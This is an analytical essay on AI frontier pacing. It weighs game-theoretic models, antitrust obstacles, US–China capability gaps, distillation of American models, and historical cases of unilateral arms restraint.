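The most doubtful assumption is that everyone agrees on the danger. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second firm thinks racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.43, compared with 0.4 for pacing, so it races. The first firm would have liked to pace, but against a rival that always races it gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races too. One skeptic is therefore enough to start a race that the other firm considers a mistake, and inspectors can't solve this because the skeptic doesn't want to pace.

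The same happens in Gan's game. In the example, each country believes that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. If one government thought the chance was 20%, racing would be worth 1.6 to it instead of 1.0, so it would gain only 0.9 from cooperation and be more tempted to cheat. Enough monitoring to deter it would cost 1.29 at the start, which is more than it would gain, so it would refuse to sign.

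Very high danger can also prevent an agreement in Gan's game, though not in Fudenberg and Koh's. If a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate of the risk, Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a much lower estimate, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop almost immediately. An agreement that relies on the threat of a new race therefore works best when both sides think a race would be bad but survivable.

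Evidence that changes a skeptic's mind may therefore do more for an agreement than better inspections. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* partly because he thought it would establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. The letter shows that senior people at rival companies are worried, but thezvi explains that its wording was deliberately vague about the dangers so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the risk is far greater than the letter suggests, criticized this as downplaying the danger. Someone who thinks the hazard is 0.3 and someone who thinks it is 0.9 could both have signed, and they would behave very differently once they had the tools to slow down.

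### Agreements between competitors

US antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. A court could treat the agreement as a way for competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act exists to prevent. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn a "naked" restriction of this kind without weighing its benefits, and even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

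Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own development schedule, but this would leave out any commitment to slow down. Existing legal protection for joint research covers such agreements only partly. The legal risk is also greatest for the conditional restraint that this view recommends, because "we will slow down if you do" sounds much more like an agreement between competitors than one company's independent decision to slow down.

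Amodei acknowledges the problem and suggests government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel, because new companies couldn't afford to comply with rules that Anthropic and OpenAI could easily meet.

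One reply is that much of the plan doesn't need an agreement between companies. Each company can admit evaluators on its own. A law that limits every developer isn't a private agreement, and Amodei prefers regulation because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and decides for itself, with no need for a deal. It is less clear that a court would see it this way if the chief executives had publicly invited each other to slow down.

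In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to work together on pacing, which they called probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their support might help a company defend itself in public, but it doesn't suspend federal law. The companies would need Congress or the federal government to allow an explicit agreement.

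The worry about a cartel is reasonable, but how much a slowdown protects the leader depends on how the slowdown is designed. If every company had to advance at the same reduced speed, Anthropic would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted. Under a common limit on capability, like the one Pachocki proposes, followers could catch up while the leader waited at the limit. Regulators who suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position should therefore prefer a capability limit to a speed limit. New companies would still need protection from the cost of compliance, for example through rules that apply only to developers close to the limit.

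## How much followers' progress depends on the leader

The earlier estimates that copying supplies about three fifths or four fifths of China's progress are both deductions, not measurements of what Chinese developers took from American ones and what they worked out themselves. That split is much harder to measure than the gap between their models.

### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because some tests are harder than others, Epoch AI estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the score that best predicts all its results. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

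The table applies that rate to scores from late May 2026.

| Developer and model | Score | Months behind the top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the American companies is uncertain. The table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates the model's score at 161, which would put Anthropic first.

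Epoch AI's own comparisons are more careful than this conversion. For each day from January to May 2026, it measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The average was four months. This test is lenient because it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the test data. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap is six months.

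Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this roughly measures China's lag too. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

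### Why the estimates differ

Amodei puts China 6 to 12 months behind the United States, while Graylin puts the gap at 2 to 3 months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap, as scaling01's figures for a single model show. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Method | Months behind |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
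| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, forecast for matching Mythos Preview | 11 |

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers are especially good at. These developers also have reason to concentrate on such tasks, since scores on rankings like this one directly affect Zhipu's share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

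Most of the figures in the table are raw leads. The 11-month figure is instead a projection, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to March 2027, when Chinese models would reach the same score on their current trend. That trend includes whatever they gain by copying, so Chinese models would probably take longer to reach that score if American companies stopped.

Percentage gaps are even less informative. In April 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month and judged it about eight months behind. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a gap of 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests. You can't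 convert that gap into months without knowing how long the leader took to get from 81.1 to 83.4.

Public scores probably make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, according to Epoch AI. According to Interconnects, Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so Chinese developers can keep improving their scores during the time that American developers spend on testing. In late 2026, a real American lead of six months or somewhat longer is therefore more likely than one of two or three months.

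### Papers, people and theft

The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets are hard to keep, partly because companies question the researchers they hire about their previous employers' methods. It thinks this is why the big American and Chinese companies are all within about a year of each other.

Chinese developers probably depend less on American companies than they once did, because they can draw on published research. Graylin notes that Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with each major model, while the leading American models are closed. China also produces 41% of the most-cited AI papers, by the AI Index's count. If the leading American companies published nothing during a pause, Chinese researchers would still have each other's papers and those from universities.

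Hiring matters most between American companies, whose staff can change jobs without moving abroad. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future judges that China's AI sector very likely benefits from recruiting abroad too, but does not estimate by how much.

Recorded Future also considers espionage an important tool for China, but warns against attributing all of China's progress to it. US prosecutors have charged a former Google engineer with trying to steal information about the company's AI supercomputers, and a South Korean court convicted a former employee of the chipmaker SK Hynix over documents on chip manufacturing. Neither case involved a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But a successful theft might never become public, so the lack of a public case doesn't show that followers gain little from theft.

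### Distillation

There is more evidence on distillation because developers can see how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic was accusing at least seven developers, and the alleged volumes were much larger.

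| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Also accused |

OpenAI and Google argue that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster and more cheaply, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

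It's hard to say how much these exchanges improved the followers' models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so part of the traffic may have served those customers rather than trained a model. If an average exchange has 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens. That is little compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's main training run, but a lot for fine-tuning, the later stage in which Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges.

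When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. It evidently expected to learn more from the newest model, so it would have lost something if Anthropic had stopped releasing new models. But an older model can still be worth copying. Zhipu gave up trying to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, which was better protected, and went back to the older Opus 4.6.

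China's government rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if the United States uses them to "contain" Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model. Graylin doubts that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, because China publishes so many papers and educates about half of the world's AI researchers. But those researchers can also copy, and the good ones are probably better at it.

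Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't estimate the share. It uses the claim to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

The two sides disagree most directly about GLM-5.3. Interconnects doesn't think distillation was the main reason for its success. Zhipu kept the same base model as in GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the later training, in which a model practices on many tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Interconnects argues that a company can't simply distil those tasks or the systems for running them. But Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Anthropic had also reported in February that Chinese developers were using Claude to grade answers and that distillers can use it to write practice tasks. Claude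 could therefore have helped with the later training, which Interconnects credits to Zhipu's own skill.

Both accounts could be partly right. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the benefits of distillation vary widely between capabilities. A developer with no training system for a skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the best model. One that already has a good system presumably gains less.

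Interconnects also reports that American data companies have begun selling practice tasks to Chinese developers, possibly the same tasks that American developers buy. A slowdown by Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't stop those sales, and the sellers might look harder for Chinese customers.

### From o1 to R1

A follower can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released previews of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. By Epoch AI's dates, that was 34 days after the full version of o1 came out. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch index, between the smaller o1-mini at 137 and the full o1 at 143.

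Four months is a very short time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably already done some of the work. The release of o1 showed everyone that this line of research was worth a large investment, but DeepSeek still needed the means to pursue it. Early reports said it had trained its model for $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, including chips bought before American restrictions tightened.

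R1 was also further behind American models than its scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which came out about a year and a half later, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Followers copied the idea within months but took much longer to make it useful.

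Nobody knows when DeepSeek would have built R1 if OpenAI had never released o1. If DeepSeek would have built it in the spring of 2025 anyway, o1 made little difference. If it would have taken until 2027, DeepSeek owed most of its progress in this case to the leader.

### What followers do for themselves

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about five times as many advanced AI chips as China in 2024. The 2026 estimates given earlier are nine and sixteen times. These estimates come from groups that count differently, but China seems to be falling further behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

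Chinese developers also use American chips, including chips outside China. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers depend on American suppliers for these chips, but not on American AI developers, so they would still have the chips if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

Followers get a lot out of the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Moonshot may have found more efficient methods, or it may have saved computing power by learning from stronger models. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

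The difference in computing power may also be smaller than it looks. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent progress, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research.

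If Kaplan is right, a follower with far fewer chips can train a competitive model once it knows the right algorithms. Having fewer chips is a greater disadvantage in finding those algorithms, because that takes many experiments. This is a reason to expect Chinese developers to depend heavily on the leader's discoveries, but it also means a few good discoveries of their own could lead to a lot of progress.

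China's researchers might make up for some of the missing chips, but the AI Futures Project doubts they could make up for much. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter. That seems too dismissive. If each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same proportion, four times the talent would make it about 90% faster.

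### Why a steady gap proves little

Chinese developers' average lag of seven months is consistent with almost any degree of dependence on the leader. If two developers never look at each other's work and both improve by 14 points a year, the gap between them stays the same. The gap can also stay the same when a follower copies the leader, as in Gan's model.

The two cases differ when the leader changes speed, as it did in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models since o1. DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model before R1, scored 133 in December 2024. At 6 points a year, the best Chinese model would have reached about 141 by April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 that month, a rate of 14 points a year.

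When the leader sped up, the followers soon sped up by about as much, as you would expect if they depended on the leader. This is the best evidence of that dependence in the public scores. But it concerns one unusually important idea, which Chinese researchers might have found anyway. It also shows only a speedup, and followers may not slow down as readily when the leader does.

A sudden loss of access to the leader's work would be another test of how much followers depend on it. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new defenses had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. If distillation was vital, the developers that relied on Claude should start to fall behind.

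It is too early to tell whether losing distilled data has slowed followers. If a developer improves by 14 points a year and half of that comes from distillation, losing 90% of the distilled data might reduce its gains by about 6 points a year. That would be 3 points in the first six months, which is about the margin of error for a new model. By early December the loss would have been only about one point, and models released by then may have been trained on data from before October.

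Chinese developers can also get around the defenses by distilling other companies' models or buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. At around the same time, they lost access to some rented American chips. Tom's Hardware expects the defenses and the loss of chips together to widen the gap to as much as nine months, but if that happens, the gap alone won't show which one caused it.

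Comparing Chinese developers would help separate the effect of distillation from that of access to chips. ByteDance bans distillation of other companies' models, while Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has found. Both reportedly rent American chips abroad. If Alibaba slows down much more than ByteDance in 2027, distillation was probably important. If they slow down equally, chips are a better explanation. The comparison would measure only the effect of distillation, because ByteDance can still read papers, hire people and see what works.

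### Secrecy and automated research

American companies are becoming more secretive and now hide more of their models' reasoning. If AI does more of the research, fewer people may understand each discovery well enough to take it to a new employer. Anthropic's *2028* argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so build AI that is better at research. It also argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its chip restrictions.

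Secrecy has limits, though. The AI Futures Project points out that if a company isolated its researchers on a secure base without phones, many of them would quit. A model would also become more attractive to steal once it could do research, because the thief would gain research capacity as well as a product.

Automated research also gives followers a new way to benefit from the leader, because they can use the leader's models to do research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research new model designs, as well as for distillation. This help could continue after a halt for as long as Alibaba had access to the existing models. Followers can increasingly use their own models for research too. In July 2026, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on chips.

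Followers will therefore probably depend less on the leader as AI takes over more of the research, even if they fall further behind. An American slowdown would then slow China less than it would have in 2026, when Chinese developers were still copying on a large scale.

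## What arms competition shows about one side holding back

AI developers have held back only briefly, so there is little evidence about how their rivals would respond over several years. Governments have held back in arms competition several times since 1900, and historians can now read many of the records. For each case, it is useful to know which country led, what it gave up, what its rival could see, what the rival did next, and what evidence there is of the rival's reasons.

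### Britain's battleships

In 1906, Britain had the world's strongest navy, and Germany was building a fleet to make Britain treat it as a world power. Britain's previous government had recommended starting four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) a year. The Liberals won the election that January, and many of them had campaigned to spend less on arms and more on social programs. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906) records that a minister told Parliament later that year that Britain would start three ships of the new Dreadnought type instead of four.

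*Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* (Sondhaus) follows the cuts and the German program year by year. The table also includes the British order of 1909.

| Budget year | Ships Britain started | Ships Germany started |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1905–6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1906–7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

Germany went from three ships to four under a law that its navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, drew up in 1907. *The Novelle of 1908* (Steinberg, 1971) prints the whole text, which is three sentences long. The law looks like a technicality because its main provision cuts the age at which Germany replaces its battleships from 25 years to 20.

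Britain probably encouraged Tirpitz more by building the Dreadnought than by holding back, because the Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large stock of them. Sondhaus thinks British complacency made the German law possible, but Britain made its deepest cut, to two ships, a few weeks after Germany had published the law. Only the earlier cut, from four ships to three, could have encouraged Tirpitz. He had also been enlarging the fleet in stages since 1898, and he refused to negotiate until it was finished.

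German officials could read about Britain's plans in the newspapers, but they couldn't easily tell what the cuts meant. According to a speaker in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, British governments had announced a program and then substantially reduced it in each of the four years up to 1906–7, so a German reader could have taken the latest cut as routine. The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, also did not claim that Britain's example would be enough. Manawatu Times' *British Naval Programme* (1907) reports him telling the House of Commons that arms spending could be dealt with only by "agreement and consent".

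In December 1908, Britain made a conditional offer. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Britain planned six ships for the following year but might build fewer if Germany slowed down. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, was interested and proposed three ships a year until 1914. Tirpitz called this a "humiliation", and the Kaiser had already refused any slowdown that summer. Like the unilateral cuts, the offer failed because the people who controlled the German program wanted a bigger fleet.

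The British Admiralty had thought two ships were enough because Britain was about a year ahead. In late 1907 Britain had nine of the new ships finished or under construction, compared with Germany's four. The Admiralty then became less certain about the German program. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, describes reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable. Sondhaus found that German shipyards had started only one ship early, by a month, but Britain ordered eight ships in 1909. Over the four budget years from 1906–7, Britain therefore started 16 ships, as many as if it had kept to four a year.

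### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended its offensive program. It destroyed its stocks over the next three years while American and foreign reporters watched. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to build a new program based on genetic engineering. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then violated the treaty for about 20 years with the world's largest such program.

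*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains the decision largely through two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern biology, a field where his country was far behind. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had colleagues who thought such weapons were pointless now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear ones.

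Nixon's decision may have strengthened those skeptics, because the United States had also concluded that biological weapons had little military use. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had only moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American programs, and the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that American work was continuing. Senior intelligence officials probably knew this was untrue. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. No tour of one site could have ruled out that the work had moved elsewhere.

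False stories from US intelligence may have made the doubts worse. In their history of the program, Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg suggest that these stories may have contributed to the Soviet expansion, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). A leader that wants others to believe it is holding back can't also bluff about what it is doing in secret.

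The Soviet Union seems to have ignored American restraint rather than taken advantage of it, although this is the case that people who distrust unilateral restraint cite most readily. Ovchinnikov's argument relied on fear of American genetic engineering, and an open American weapons program would have made it more convincing. The Soviet government documents are still secret, so Zilinskas had to infer much of this from interviews with scientists who took no part in the top-level decisions.

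### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On July 2, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a treaty that would leave underground tests legal, a compromise he had rejected when the Americans and British offered it in 1962. The three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, eight weeks after the speech (National Security Archive, 2013). It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

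Kennedy gave up little, because both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962 and could continue testing underground. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, so neither needed inspectors on the other's territory. Underground tests are hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and talks on banning them had stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three.

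It isn't clear how much the speech achieved. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout. Khrushchev may have been ready for a deal anyway. Still, the speech gave him a way to accept the earlier offer without seeming to back down, and he changed his position within weeks.

The arms race hardly slowed. According to the National Security Archive, the treaty even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. Restraint had spread from one side to the other, but only in a form that let both keep developing weapons.

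### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons. It would also remove all nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two thirds. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act alone but challenged the Soviet Union to do something comparable.

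The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did so eight days later. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991), by his adviser, includes the list of measures that Gorbachev gave Bush that October. The Soviet Union was taking 503 long-range missiles with 1,154 warheads off alert and would cut its strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by a recent treaty. It also stopped nuclear tests for a year and set deadlines from 1995 to 2000 for destroying its tactical weapons.

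The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads. The agency doubted that he could carry them out, but Russia largely did. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, give an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical warheads in 1991, of which the cuts would have left about 5,000 by the early 2000s. The total American nuclear stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994.

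Nobody verified that the two sides kept these pledges, and they never agreed on starting numbers. The Americans took a promise to put warheads in "central storage" to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could carry them, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by a particular department of the defense ministry, including some at naval bases. In 2004, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, but it seems to have continued destroying warheads.

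Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to cut. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and he feared losing control of its weapons, which were spread over 14 of its 15 republics, according to the National Security Archive's *The End of the Soviet Union 1991* (2021). Sokov and Potter report that a group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some of them. The Soviet military had begun bringing tactical weapons back from most republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev had also been making many of Bush's proposals for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*.

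Bush's announcement therefore probably made the Soviet cuts deeper and faster, but the Soviets already wanted to make cuts. Bush also told Gorbachev about the measures before announcing them, much as Bidgood and Revill recommend, according to a call transcript described in History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

Two later presidents tried something similar with Russia. In 2001, George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013, Barack Obama suggested that both countries lower their limit on strategic warheads by about a third. Russia refused unless the talks also covered missile defense and long-range conventional weapons. An informal offer worked best when the Russian government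 already wanted what the Americans were offering.

### Restraint that lasted for a while, or spread to the wrong countries

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first, in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain continued theirs, and the Soviets resumed that autumn. All three countries then stopped in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. This moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors or a treaty.

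On August 31, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the decision to the deadlock over inspecting underground explosions. In a secret assessment that September, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961), American intelligence agencies gave considerable weight to pressure from the Soviet military. France had begun testing in 1960, and the Soviet Union and the West were in a crisis over Berlin.

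The Soviets had prepared in secret and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of about 50 megatons, according to a chronology on the website of the human rights group ICAAD. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the Americans weren't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that new Soviet designs would affect the military balance within a few months. A country could find out late that its rival had resumed testing without serious harm, because turning a test into a usable weapon took time. An AI developer has less protection from such a delay, since a rival can use a new model as soon as training ends.

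A more recent American pledge spread widely, but not to the countries it most needed to reach. In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. By the end of 2023, at least 37 countries had made the same promise, but Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, had not.

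In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution supporting the pledge. Russia and China voted against it. They have long preferred a treaty on weapons in space, and they object that a test ban lets the United States keep what it has already developed. The United States had shot down a satellite in 2008, so it had less need for another test. Most of the countries that joined the pledge gave up even less, because they had no such weapon to test. A long list of AI companies adopting a safety practice could be similarly misleading if the leader's closest competitors are not on it.

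### Letting the rival go first

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Most members hoped that American restraint would set an example. Two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to promise the same restraint. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

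Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the advice at little risk. The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets tested a much weaker design in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb only in November 1955. York thought that if the Americans had waited until the 1953 test to start in earnest, they would have had their own bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon after. Meanwhile, the Americans had a much larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design about 30 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

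Soviet records and memoirs have since made it seem less likely that the Soviets would have held back if the United States had. Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb by 1946, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov came up with the design they tested in 1953. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have continued either way. However, the Soviet government ordered faster work less than a month after Truman's public announcement, so the American decision may have affected the pace of the Soviet program.

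York's narrower argument, that waiting would have put the United States at little disadvantage, holds up better. The accepted dates of the Soviet tests haven't changed, and without an American bomb to imitate, the Soviets might have taken longer. Some American physicists suspect that the Soviets learned something from the fallout of the 1952 American test, though Soviet scientists who worked on the bomb denied it. York's argument depends on the United States noticing the Soviet test and catching up quickly, and the country had the laboratories and bomb material to catch up.

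Nineteenth-century Britain tended to wait for other navies to introduce new types of warship, because it had by far the largest fleet and any new type threatened to make its ships obsolete. In 1858, Baldwin Walker, the official in charge of designing British warships, advised against introducing major changes until a foreign navy forced Britain to respond. France launched the *Gloire*, the first seagoing ironclad battleship, in 1859. Britain launched the larger and faster *Warrior* a year later, and its shipyards eventually outbuilt the French.

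This policy worked because Britain could build more ships than France once it knew what to build. An American AI industry with many times China's computing power is in a similar position, and could perhaps let a Chinese developer reach some dangerous capability first and then overtake it. But *Gloire* could not help French engineers design the next ship, whereas an AI that does research would give whoever had it first a growing advantage. Britain itself abandoned the policy when it built HMS *Dreadnought*.

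### Do rivals' budgets respond to each other?

A few famous cases can't show how rivals usually behave, so researchers have also looked for patterns in military spending. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson started this work between the world wars. Let x be the leader's military spending and y the follower's. In Richardson's model, the follower's spending changes each year by

lx − by + h

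Here l is how strongly the follower reacts to the leader, b is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and h is any grievance or ambition that would make it arm even without a rival. The leader's spending follows an equation of the same form. If both sides react strongly enough compared with the burdens, their spending grows without limit.

In the model, if the leader cuts its spending by 10 and makes the cut permanent, the follower's spending eventually falls by 10 × l/b. With l = 0.1 and b = 0.2, that is a fall of 5, or half the leader's cut. The follower adjusts slowly, spending only about 0.9 less after one year and about 3.2 less after five. In this model, a leader that gave up after a year would see little response, even from a rival that would have followed a lasting cut.

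The value of h doesn't affect these reductions. A follower as ambitious as Tirpitz's Germany could keep spending heavily and still spend less than it would have if the leader hadn't cut. Historians usually notice the heavy spending, which is one reason a partial response is easy to miss.

Richardson found that his equations fitted the spending of the main European alliances before the First World War very well, but he had only a few years of data. Later researchers used a stricter test. They checked whether one country's past spending helps to predict its rival's once you already know the rival's own past spending, and found that often it doesn't. In a 2007 review, the economists Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found that stable relationships of the kind Richardson described were hard to establish, though India and Pakistan were among the more promising pairs.

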